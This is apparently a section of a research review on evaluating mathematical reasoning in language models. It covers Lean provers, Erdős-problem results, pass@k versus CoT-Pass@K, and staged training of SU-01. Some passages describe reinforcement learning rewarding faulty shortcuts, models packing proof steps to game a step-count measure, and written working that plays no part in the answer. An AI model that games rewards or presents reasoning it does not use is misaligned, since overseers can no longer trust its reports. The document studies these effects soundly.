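### Prose and formal proofs on the same problems

In 2025, models were much better at writing proofs in prose than in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs for 114 PutnamBench problems, and almost 83% were correct. They gave Gemini the final answer when a problem had one, because formal provers get it too. The best formal model in their comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of PutnamBench. Grading errors could not explain a fourfold difference. But the two models were trained differently, so the gap does not measure how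 much harder it is to write the same proof in Lean.

Formal provers have since solved every problem in PutnamBench, which has grown slightly. The figures in the table come from Tsoukalas, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) and the company's 2026 update.

| Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods in the first evaluation | 1 of 640 |
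| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 64 attempts per problem | 86 of 660 |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.0 | 331 of 660 |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 |

Leaked solutions cannot explain all of this progress, because formal provers also did well on the December 2025 Putnam as soon as it took place. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver received the problems as each part of the exam began and solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time.

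Aleph's perfect score took an average of six hours, $74 and about 2,500 calls to Lean per problem, according to Logical Intelligence, which raised the spending limit for problems Aleph had not yet solved. Gemini wrote its prose proofs without a system like Aleph around it. In late 2025, the best of several simple set-ups in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) found 213 PutnamBench proofs, about a third as many as Aleph found that December. Much of a formal score can therefore come from the system around the model.

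### Training gains measured in Lean

ByteDance first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Seed-Prover 1.5 to work with Lean, search Mathlib and run Python. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted a complete proof and −1 if it did not. For this stage, it left out problems that the model could already prove easily or could not prove at all.

Over more than 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, though some of that gain could be memorization. Its results on a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems also kept rising, which is better evidence of improvement. Extra computation does not seem to be the cause, because the average training attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and from about 15 tool calls to 10.

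The comparison with Seed-Prover 1.0 is harder to interpret because the new prover combines reinforcement learning with new tools and a different way of building proofs, and the two systems had different computing budgets. The new prover on its own solved 359 of PutnamBench's 660 problems, against 331 for the older system. It also solved 57 of 100 problems at about the level of an honors or graduate course, up from 35, but only 10 of 100 at doctoral level, up from 9.

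The main result in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, 88% on PutnamBench, also depends on a larger workflow. One model writes a proof in prose, another breaks it into lemmas in Lean, and the prover tries to prove the lemmas. The prover scored 54% on its own, so the workflow adds about 34 points.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *REAP*. They trained a small prover, Reaper-1, on its own Lean-verified proofs and tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, with up to 32 attempts at each. Its score rose from 62.3% to 79.9%, or from 152 problems to 195. After training, it still solved at least 151 of the 152 problems it had solved before. The paired formula from the discussion of noise gives a 95% range of about 13 to 22 points for the gain, so the gain is far too large to attribute to luck.

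On problems the model could solve both before and after training, the average number of steps in its proofs also fell from 21.7 to 5.2. The training favored proofs with fewer steps, regardless of how much each step contained. The typical step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took more than three times as long to check. Wang and colleagues think the model became better at finding useful intermediate results, but they also point out that it learned to pack several operations into one step. Although Lean verified every proof, the number of steps had become a poor measure of how direct the arguments were.

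If the reward depends only on the finished proof, a proof that fails on its last line gets the same reward as one that fails on its first. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also rewarded individual tactics (proof steps) based on Lean's error messages, which means people don't have to label any steps. When a proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one reward, and the tactic that caused it and all later ones get another. When the proof succeeds, every tactic gets full credit.

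Kim and Yun applied this method to two models with seven billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate-level theorems.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | miniF2F | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.8% |
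| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | ProofNet | 17.7% | 18.5% |

The largest gain is about six problems out of 244. STP-Lean also gained 1.4 points on ProofNet with 32 attempts, but that gain disappeared with 64. Training may have helped it find the same proofs in fewer attempts, although differences this small could also be noise. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the "after" models also had additional ordinary training. Kim and Yun report that step rewards did better than rewards for finished proofs alone in most settings. However, a tactic that Lean accepts may be logically sound without advancing the proof.

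If a model gets the same budget before and after training and the formal statements are right, a higher Lean score means that the trained version finds valid arguments for more problems. A test that checks only final answers cannot guarantee this. The higher Lean score doesn't show whether the model improved at mathematics or at writing Lean. To find out, a developer could give both versions the same correct prose proofs to translate into Lean. If the trained version is much better at this, some of its gain probably comes from skill in Lean.

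A better Lean score is also weak evidence that the model's prose is rigorous. Seed-Prover 1.5 reasons in ordinary language between its calls to Lean, but its reward depends only on whether the final Lean proof passes. A confused explanation before a correct formal proof therefore loses no reward, much as flawed reasoning before a correct answer loses none when only the final answer is graded. People or models would have to grade the prose to find out whether training had improved it.

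### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős combines formal checking with open problems. Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalog of the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. From the 652 then listed as unsolved, Bloom chose 68 conjectures for the benchmark that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access.

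In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of Astra's solutions concerns infinite networks in which any finite part can be two-colored after deleting a few connections. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks would need infinitely many colors, however few deletions each part required. Astra proved that three colors are enough when the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

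The budget affected this small score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used an older model's prices and let some attempts cost more than $540. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the solution cost $405 and did not count.

No published proof of any of these conjectures existed in August 2026, so the five models could not have memorized one. They could still have combined known methods, as mathematicians do, and Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing technique. Experts therefore have to judge how new the ideas in a solution are.

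A single success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, but it says little about how often the model would succeed. Epoch AI ran the same version of Astra again on many of the problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Counting the original run, it solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
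| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Announcing only the five solutions would also leave out 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems. OpenAI did report in its October release how many problems it had tried. According to Leech and colleagues, the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems.

The repeated attempts also help in comparing models, because a score of two against zero could easily be luck on its own. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in the scored run, and it solved both in all ten of its attempts. Each of the other four models failed on both, which would have been unlikely for a model of equal ability.

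Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, with many of the solutions in OpenAI's release. Later models' training data may include those solutions. Epoch AI suggests leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This prevents models from scoring by recalling a published proof, but it favors newer models. Leaving out all 17 would remove both of Astra's scored successes, so Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, and a newer model would need only one solution to beat it.

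## Whether rewarding right answers improves the reasoning

In training, Seed-Prover 1.5 received a reward only when Lean accepted every step of a proof. Most reasoning models train on the final answer, which is easier to check, so a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Some researchers argue that this training only helps a model find solutions it could already reach, while others argue that it also makes the working valid more often. Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

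### Success in any of *k* attempts

Running exactly *k* attempts at a problem and noting whether any succeeds gives a very noisy estimate of pass@k. Evaluators instead run a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the right ones, *c*. They then calculate how often a random choice of *k* attempts from the *n* would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true chance over many repetitions. A simpler method calculates 1 − (1 − 2/8)⁴, or 0.68, but its estimates are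 too low on average.

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problems, while pass@k for a large *k* mostly measures the share it can solve at all, so training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@100 falls to 60%.

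### More reliable on fewer problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the study that started the dispute, found roughly this pattern. It used six mathematics benchmarks to compare open models before and after answer-rewarded training. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds.

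They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in pass@256 equals about 43 problems, more than chance would usually produce. Most of it came after step 150, when pass@1 was rising only slowly. Five other training algorithms, compared with the 150-step model, left pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

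Yue and colleagues conclude that answer-rewarded training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions, averaged over tokens, and found that it predicted them about as well as its own more likely solutions. This test covered only two problems, and the average can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

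By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to imitate solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every *k*. A model of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but this one learned from a larger model's solutions rather than from rewards for its own.

The losses at large *k* matter most to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. For example, a developer can run 256 attempts at a proof and keep one that passes Lean's check. A student who asks for one solution to a homework problem gains more from the rise in pass@1.

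### Counting only attempts with valid working

Pass@k becomes less reliable as *k* grows because lucky guesses can solve more of the problems. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times on each AIME problem would get at least one right answer on 64% of the problems. Models do not guess at random, but a base model that writes varied, careless solutions can also get many right answers by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such answers explain why base models appear to catch up. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge also accepts its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written working. The formula is the same except that *c* is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If the judge accepts only one of the two right attempts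 in the earlier example, CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 0.50, instead of 0.79.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with rewards for correct answers, at values of *k* up to 1,024. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three.

On ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues saw the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every *k* on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, two sets of easier competition problems that the base model could solve properly within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions. They suggest that Minerva's subject and answer formats differed too much from the training data.

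The base model solved one 2024 AIME problem by luck, the kind of solution that was meant to be excluded. The problem concerns a rhombus *ABCD* whose corners lie on the hyperbola *x*²/20 − *y*²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the largest number that is less than *BD*² for every such rhombus, which is 480. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, which would have given 960, but then it put a corner in the wrong place and got 480.

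Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a valid solution to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. They found the same crossing in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. Lucky answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though six AIME problems are too few to show how much luck contributes.

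### Testing the judge

The evidence from CoT-Pass@K depends on a small model's ability to detect faulty reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested that judge and two larger ones on 720 solutions from recent Qwen models, all with right answers, and on four altered copies of each. The table shows how often the judges accepted each version, with rounded figures for the truncated copies.

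| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the working did not affect any of the judges' assessments. The larger two mainly detected wrong answers, and they accepted these more often when the wrong answer also appeared in the working. The original judge also accepted most of the wrong answers.

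These edits are milder than many real errors. Changing one number in a long solution may amount to a typo that doesn't affect later steps, and a fair grader might overlook it. The judge also accepts seven in ten wrong answers. This matters less for CoT-Pass@K, which discards wrong answers before judging, but it still makes the judge a poor basis for a claim about rigor.

Leniency alone cannot explain the AIME result, however. A judge that accepted lucky solutions would narrow the gap, because the base model supposedly has more of them. A false gap would appear only if the judge rejected every valid solution the base model wrote to some of the problems. This might happen if the judge penalized the way base models write, such as skipping steps. Taşaltı and colleagues did not test for this. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but a convincing test would need experts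 to read both models' accepted and rejected solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

For newer models, CoT-Pass@64 differs little from pass@64. Taşaltı and colleagues ran 64 attempts at each problem in a Turkish olympiad and in the 2026 AIME, which they tested in three languages. On average, CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points below pass@64 for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points below for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, which have at most nine billion parameters. The main judge accepted 61.6% of the older models' right-answer solutions and 94.8% of the newer models'. Newer models may reach fewer right answers by luck, or they may write in a way that hides their errors from the judge. The gap at 64 attempts is also insensitive to flawed solutions, since a problem counts if the judge accepts one solution, and the newer models often had dozens accepted.

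### What the reward favors

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding right answers should improve the reasoning. It uses three quantities from the formula for an answer-checked score: the valid share *p*, the chance α that a valid attempt gets the right answer, and the lucky-answer rate β. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, that the model makes many attempts at each problem, and that some attempts succeed and some fail.

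The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Training favors attempts with a positive advantage. For a large group, that formula gives the average reward, μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of attempt gives the average advantages:

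- valid attempts: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
- flawed attempts: (β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, valid attempts have a positive advantage on average and flawed attempts have a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises the share of valid attempts, even though the reward does not depend on the working.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion is about averages, and β averages over errors that succeed at very different rates. Suppose *p* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, so the average reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. If one in ten of all attempts uses a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time, the other flawed attempts must succeed about 13% of the time to keep β at 0.2.

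| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Faulty shortcut | 10% | 60% | +0.39 |
| Other flawed attempts | 60% | 13% | −0.56 |

Training reinforces the shortcut because it succeeds more often than the average attempt. This may be temporary, because if valid attempts become common enough to push the average reward above the shortcut's 0.6, the shortcut's advantage turns negative and training starts to remove it. This reversal cannot happen when the shortcut nearly always works, like setting the three variables equal in the earlier inequality problem about the largest constant *C*.

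The theorem also doesn't account for the fact that a model chooses a method before the attempt turns out to be valid or invalid. Suppose half of a model's attempts at such a problem try equal values and get the right answer 95% of the time. The other half attempt a proof. Of these, 60% get the right answer, including 50% that do so with a valid argument. Valid attempts are always right here, so α = 1, while β = 0.70, and the theorem's condition holds. But trying equal values gets a higher average reward than attempting a proof. If the model learns which method to choose faster than it learns to complete proofs, the share of its attempts that are valid will fall.

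Wen and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning can become more likely when α is not greater than β, and that the theorem covers only the training problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines a related limit by modeling reasoning as a series of choices between possible next steps, with a reward only at the end. A poor starting model usually goes wrong later even after a correct early step, so that step may not lead to a correct answer often enough to stand out. Training can then provably settle on a worse method, even when the task is a very simple combination of steps.

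Whether β rises or falls in practice is therefore an empirical question. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-32B and used their judge to check solutions from successive checkpoints. Among attempts with right answers, the share whose reasoning the judge accepted rose from the first steps onward, on both easier and harder training problems. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier problems right, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those solutions. The trend favors Wen and colleagues' view, though the judge may have accepted more solutions because they were written more clearly. Gains can also have causes the theorem doesn't cover, as *Spurious Rewards* showed with random rewards.

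### Working that the answer does not depend on

A model can also write out reasoning that plays no part in producing its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how training that rewards right answers affects this.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model uses its working. They cut the working off after each token and record the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* tokens and *p*_T is the probability after all *T* tokens, then

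CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the working.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the working alone. The answer is deleted wherever it appears in the working, and GPT-4o mini is asked to follow what remains, once with the question and once without it. The solution scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they differ.

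They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises whose answers a program can check. The tasks include rotating a matrix, counting letters, and solving small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17, even though training generally raised accuracy. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A Llama model's written reasoning on one number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

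On many of these tasks, the model did not need to write out its working. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote out their working. On the remaining tasks, the models that wrote out their working were about 18 points more accurate.

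Two remedies helped. The first, tried on eight tasks with very low scores, was supervised fine-tuning on o3-mini's worked solutions with the final answers removed. During the reinforcement learning that followed, SR fell below 0.1 with no examples but reached about 0.65 with 64 examples and about 0.75 with 512. CIR ended around 0.4 with either number of examples, and final accuracy also rose when there were enough examples. The second remedy, which needs no worked solutions, was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't raising SR just by copying the question into its working, the researchers removed restatements of the question and still found an improvement.

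Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A model can depend heavily on a false argument, and a reader can follow that argument to the same wrong answer. A valid solution can also score low on SR if it relies on numbers in the question without repeating them. The results still show that rewarding right answers can leave the written reasoning useless, mostly on tasks that a small model can learn to do without it.

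Results were more encouraging in competition mathematics. Training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The model probably needed its working to solve these problems, so rewarding right answers encouraged it to write working it could use.

### Looking inside a small model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in the model itself. They used GSM8K problems to examine 13 checkpoints from the answer-rewarded training of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B. From the first checkpoint to the last, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Coverage did not shrink, unlike in the study by Yue and colleagues.

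They then planted arithmetic errors in solutions the model had got right, such as adding 3 to a number in an early step. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell altered solutions from unaltered ones at a later step. The probes' accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, showed no clear trend for any of the three kinds of error. For the error of adding 3, it stayed between 0.798 and 0.840.

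Finding no change might mean only that the method can't detect one, so they also used it to tell early checkpoints from late ones. This probe scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the steps before it. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, and Bangera and Gupta themselves limit the claim to one model and one task. The rise in pass@256, from 121 to 124 of 128 problems solved, could easily be luck. Bangera and Gupta take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but their earliest checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, so they have no measurement from before training. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the period they studied, so there may have been little internal change to find. GSM8K problems are also easy, and detecting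 a wrong sum is a small part of writing a valid olympiad solution.

### Training on problems the model could not solve

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts will produce a success in only about 3% of groups of eight. In ordinary answer-rewarded training, the model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly often, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw so few new solutions.

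Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. They had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then trained it with rewards for right answers on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, remeasuring the model's limits before each round.

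The new method raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary answer-rewarded training lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of these but left 350 unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that their base models could solve.

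This is good evidence that a training program can increase the number of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding right answers, because the ordinary runs had no teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves. It is hard to say how much the rewards added without a run that used the same 60 or so solutions but no reinforcement learning.

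Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions scored 0% here on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME. With 256 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME, whereas guessing integers at random would solve about 23% on average. Many attempts may have reached the output limit or ended without a readable answer. In the audit of CoT-Pass@K, raising the output limit for two recent Qwen models increased pass@64 on the English AIME from 40.0% to 96.7% without any training. Some of the problems that Cai and colleagues count as newly solved may likewise reflect the model learning to finish its answers.

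Ordinary training did not always narrow coverage in their experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did, but cut Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Earlier studies also disagree. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new patterns of reasoning, but Wen and colleagues note that it also found some loss in pass@k. They report that another 2025 study, *AceReason-Nemotron*, found gains at *k* up to 1,024. These studies differ in starting model, choice of problems and length of training, so answer-rewarded training probably has no single effect on coverage.

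### Disputes about facts and disputes about measures

Yue et al. and Wen et al. agree about the pass@k curves but disagree about whether a problem counts as solved when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. More data on the same curves cannot settle that disagreement. Pass@k suits someone who needs only a correct answer and can recognize one, but someone who will rely on the reasoning needs a measure that also checks it.

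Whether a solution counts as "new" also depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. If it finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will probably miss it in 1,024 attempts and almost certainly find it in 100,000. A claim that a base model "already contains" a solution therefore needs a value of *k*, the number of attempts. When *k* is small enough to be practical, making a very rare solution common can be as useful as creating a new one.

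Other disagreements are factual. One is over how many of a base model's rare right answers come with valid arguments. Yue and colleagues' readers found at least one valid argument for most of the hard problems, while Wen and colleagues' judge rejected enough solutions to produce a large gap between the base and trained models on the AIME. The two studies used models of different sizes, but experts could resolve much of the conflict by reading both sets of solutions under the same rules. Another disagreement is over whether longer training keeps reducing coverage, as in the 450-step run, or eventually extends it. An experiment could settle that for a given model by fixing *k* and the output limit and including a control run for any teacher's solutions.

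The valid share *p* concerns a single attempt, and none of these disputes is mainly about it. For Yue and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% on problems outside the training set. If valid attempts always get the right answer, and half of the right answers before training were lucky, the valid share started at about 5%. For it not to have risen, more than four in five of the right answers after training would have to be lucky. That is possible if training taught the model little except shortcuts, but the judge's verdicts during the DAPO run are evidence against this. A gain this large probably included more valid arguments, even if the model had become less likely to find a solution in 256 attempts.

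This reasoning applies only to questions with a short answer. To find out whether a model has gotten better at writing proofs, someone has to grade its proofs before and after a stage of answer-rewarded training, such as the one in SU-01's program.

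## Training runs measured on both answers and proofs

Li and colleagues tested SU-01 on IMO-AnswerBench and both halves of IMO-ProofBench after every training stage, so their results show how each stage affected the model's answers and its proofs. The scores in this table are percentages, measured without test-time scaling.

| Model after | IMO-AnswerBench | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
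| No new training | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Answer-rewarded training | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Proof-rewarded training | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs.

### What went into each stage

The starting model, P1-30B-A3B, had already been trained with reinforcement learning on physics olympiad problems. It answered more than two-thirds of the IMO-AnswerBench questions correctly but received only a third of the marks on the basic proofs and 13 of the 210 marks on the advanced ones.

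The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and covered mathematics, science and programming. Li and colleagues removed examples longer than 8,192 tokens. After four passes through the rest, the model's answer score fell by 9 points, while its score on basic proofs rose by 24 points and its score on advanced proofs more than doubled.

Answer-rewarded training then ran for 96 steps on 8,967 problems with checkable answers. A program compared each answer with the key, first as text and then as a mathematical expression, and a language model judged the answers the program could not match. The answer score rose by 17 points. Proof scores rose by 19 points on the basic set and 10 on the advanced set, although the reward did not depend on the argument.

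Proof-rewarded training ran for another 104 steps and added 16,287 problems without easily checked answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored each whole solution 1 or 0, except in physics. When most attempts at a problem failed, the training program turned the failures into repair exercises, which made up about a fifth of the training material. When only one attempt in eight succeeded, the program saved that attempt and reused it until the model could solve the problem about half the time. The answer score and the basic proof score each changed by less than half a point, but the advanced proof score rose by 13 points.

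A developer who looked only at the answers would call the fine-tuning a mistake and skip the last stage, while one who looked only at the advanced proofs would keep all three stages and rate the last one highest. The last stage also looks worthless on the basic proofs, so the difficulty of the problems matters as well as whether answers or proofs are graded. The AIME would have been even less informative, since SU-01's scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams rose by about four points each over the whole of training, or roughly one question in 30.

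### Why fine-tuning lowered the answer score

Li and colleagues think fine-tuning moved the model away from quickly finding an answer and toward searching for a proof and checking it. On that account, more careful work lowered the answer score. If the model stopped guessing, for example, its lucky-answer rate would fall, and its answer score could fall even while its valid share rose.

Fine-tuning can evidently damage abilities that a model already has, which may explain part of the drop. In their own experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model three times on a slightly different set of examples, changing only the order between runs. The model scored 55.8% on IMO-AnswerBench when each pass began with the examples least predictable to the starting model, 39.5% with a random order, and 24.3% when each pass began with the most predictable examples. All three runs used the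 same proofs, so learning to be more rigorous cannot explain the 31-point range. SU-01 probably suffered some damage from fine-tuning even with the best of the three orders.

If so, part of the 17-point rise during answer-rewarded training was recovery. The final answer score is only 8 points above the starting model's.

### Whether answer rewards improved the proofs

Recovery cannot explain the proof scores in the same way. The model's score on the basic proofs rose from 33.8% to 76.7% after training that rewarded right answers. This supports Wen and colleagues' view that such training can make valid arguments more common.

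However, P1 had already been through reinforcement learning and still wrote poor proofs, and Li and colleagues observe that its solutions often lacked the structure of a rigorous proof. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to write and check proofs, and answer rewards may then have made it succeed more often. Answer rewards alone might have improved its proofs much less.

Longer attempts could also explain some of the gain. The fine-tuning examples were all shorter than 8,192 tokens, but during reinforcement learning an attempt could run to 160,000. If fine-tuning had taught the model to stop early and reinforcement learning then taught it to keep going, both answer and proof scores would rise. Learning to use a longer attempt well is a real improvement, but it is different from making fewer mistakes in an attempt of the same length. The average length of an attempt after each stage would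 help to distinguish the two.

### Models with similar answer scores

Li and colleagues also ran other models of about the same size, and they all answered without test-time scaling.

| Model | AMO-Bench | IMO-AnswerBench | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU-01 | 59.8% | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.8% | 78.0% | 39.1% | 7.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 40.8% | 80.5% | 77.1% | 28.6% |
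| GLM-4.7-Flash | 53.8% | 73.8% | 51.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39.3% | 74.0% | 46.7% | 16.2% |

SU-01 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are almost tied on both answer tests, so their answer scores give no reason to prefer SU-01. Over all 60 proofs, however, SU-01 scored 57.6% and Qwen 23.1%, a gap far too large to be due to luck in the choice of problems. The comparison does not measure the effect of SU-01's training, since the two models had different starting points.

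*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that also did well on proofs. Its fine-tuning included about 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, with the text again coming from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two models in the table that learned from Speciale's proofs are also the only two that scored above 50% overall on IMO-ProofBench. Speciale scored 56.0% when Li and colleagues tested it. Imitating its proofs may account for much of the two models' lead over the others, though SU-01 had reached only 36% overall when its fine-tuning ended.

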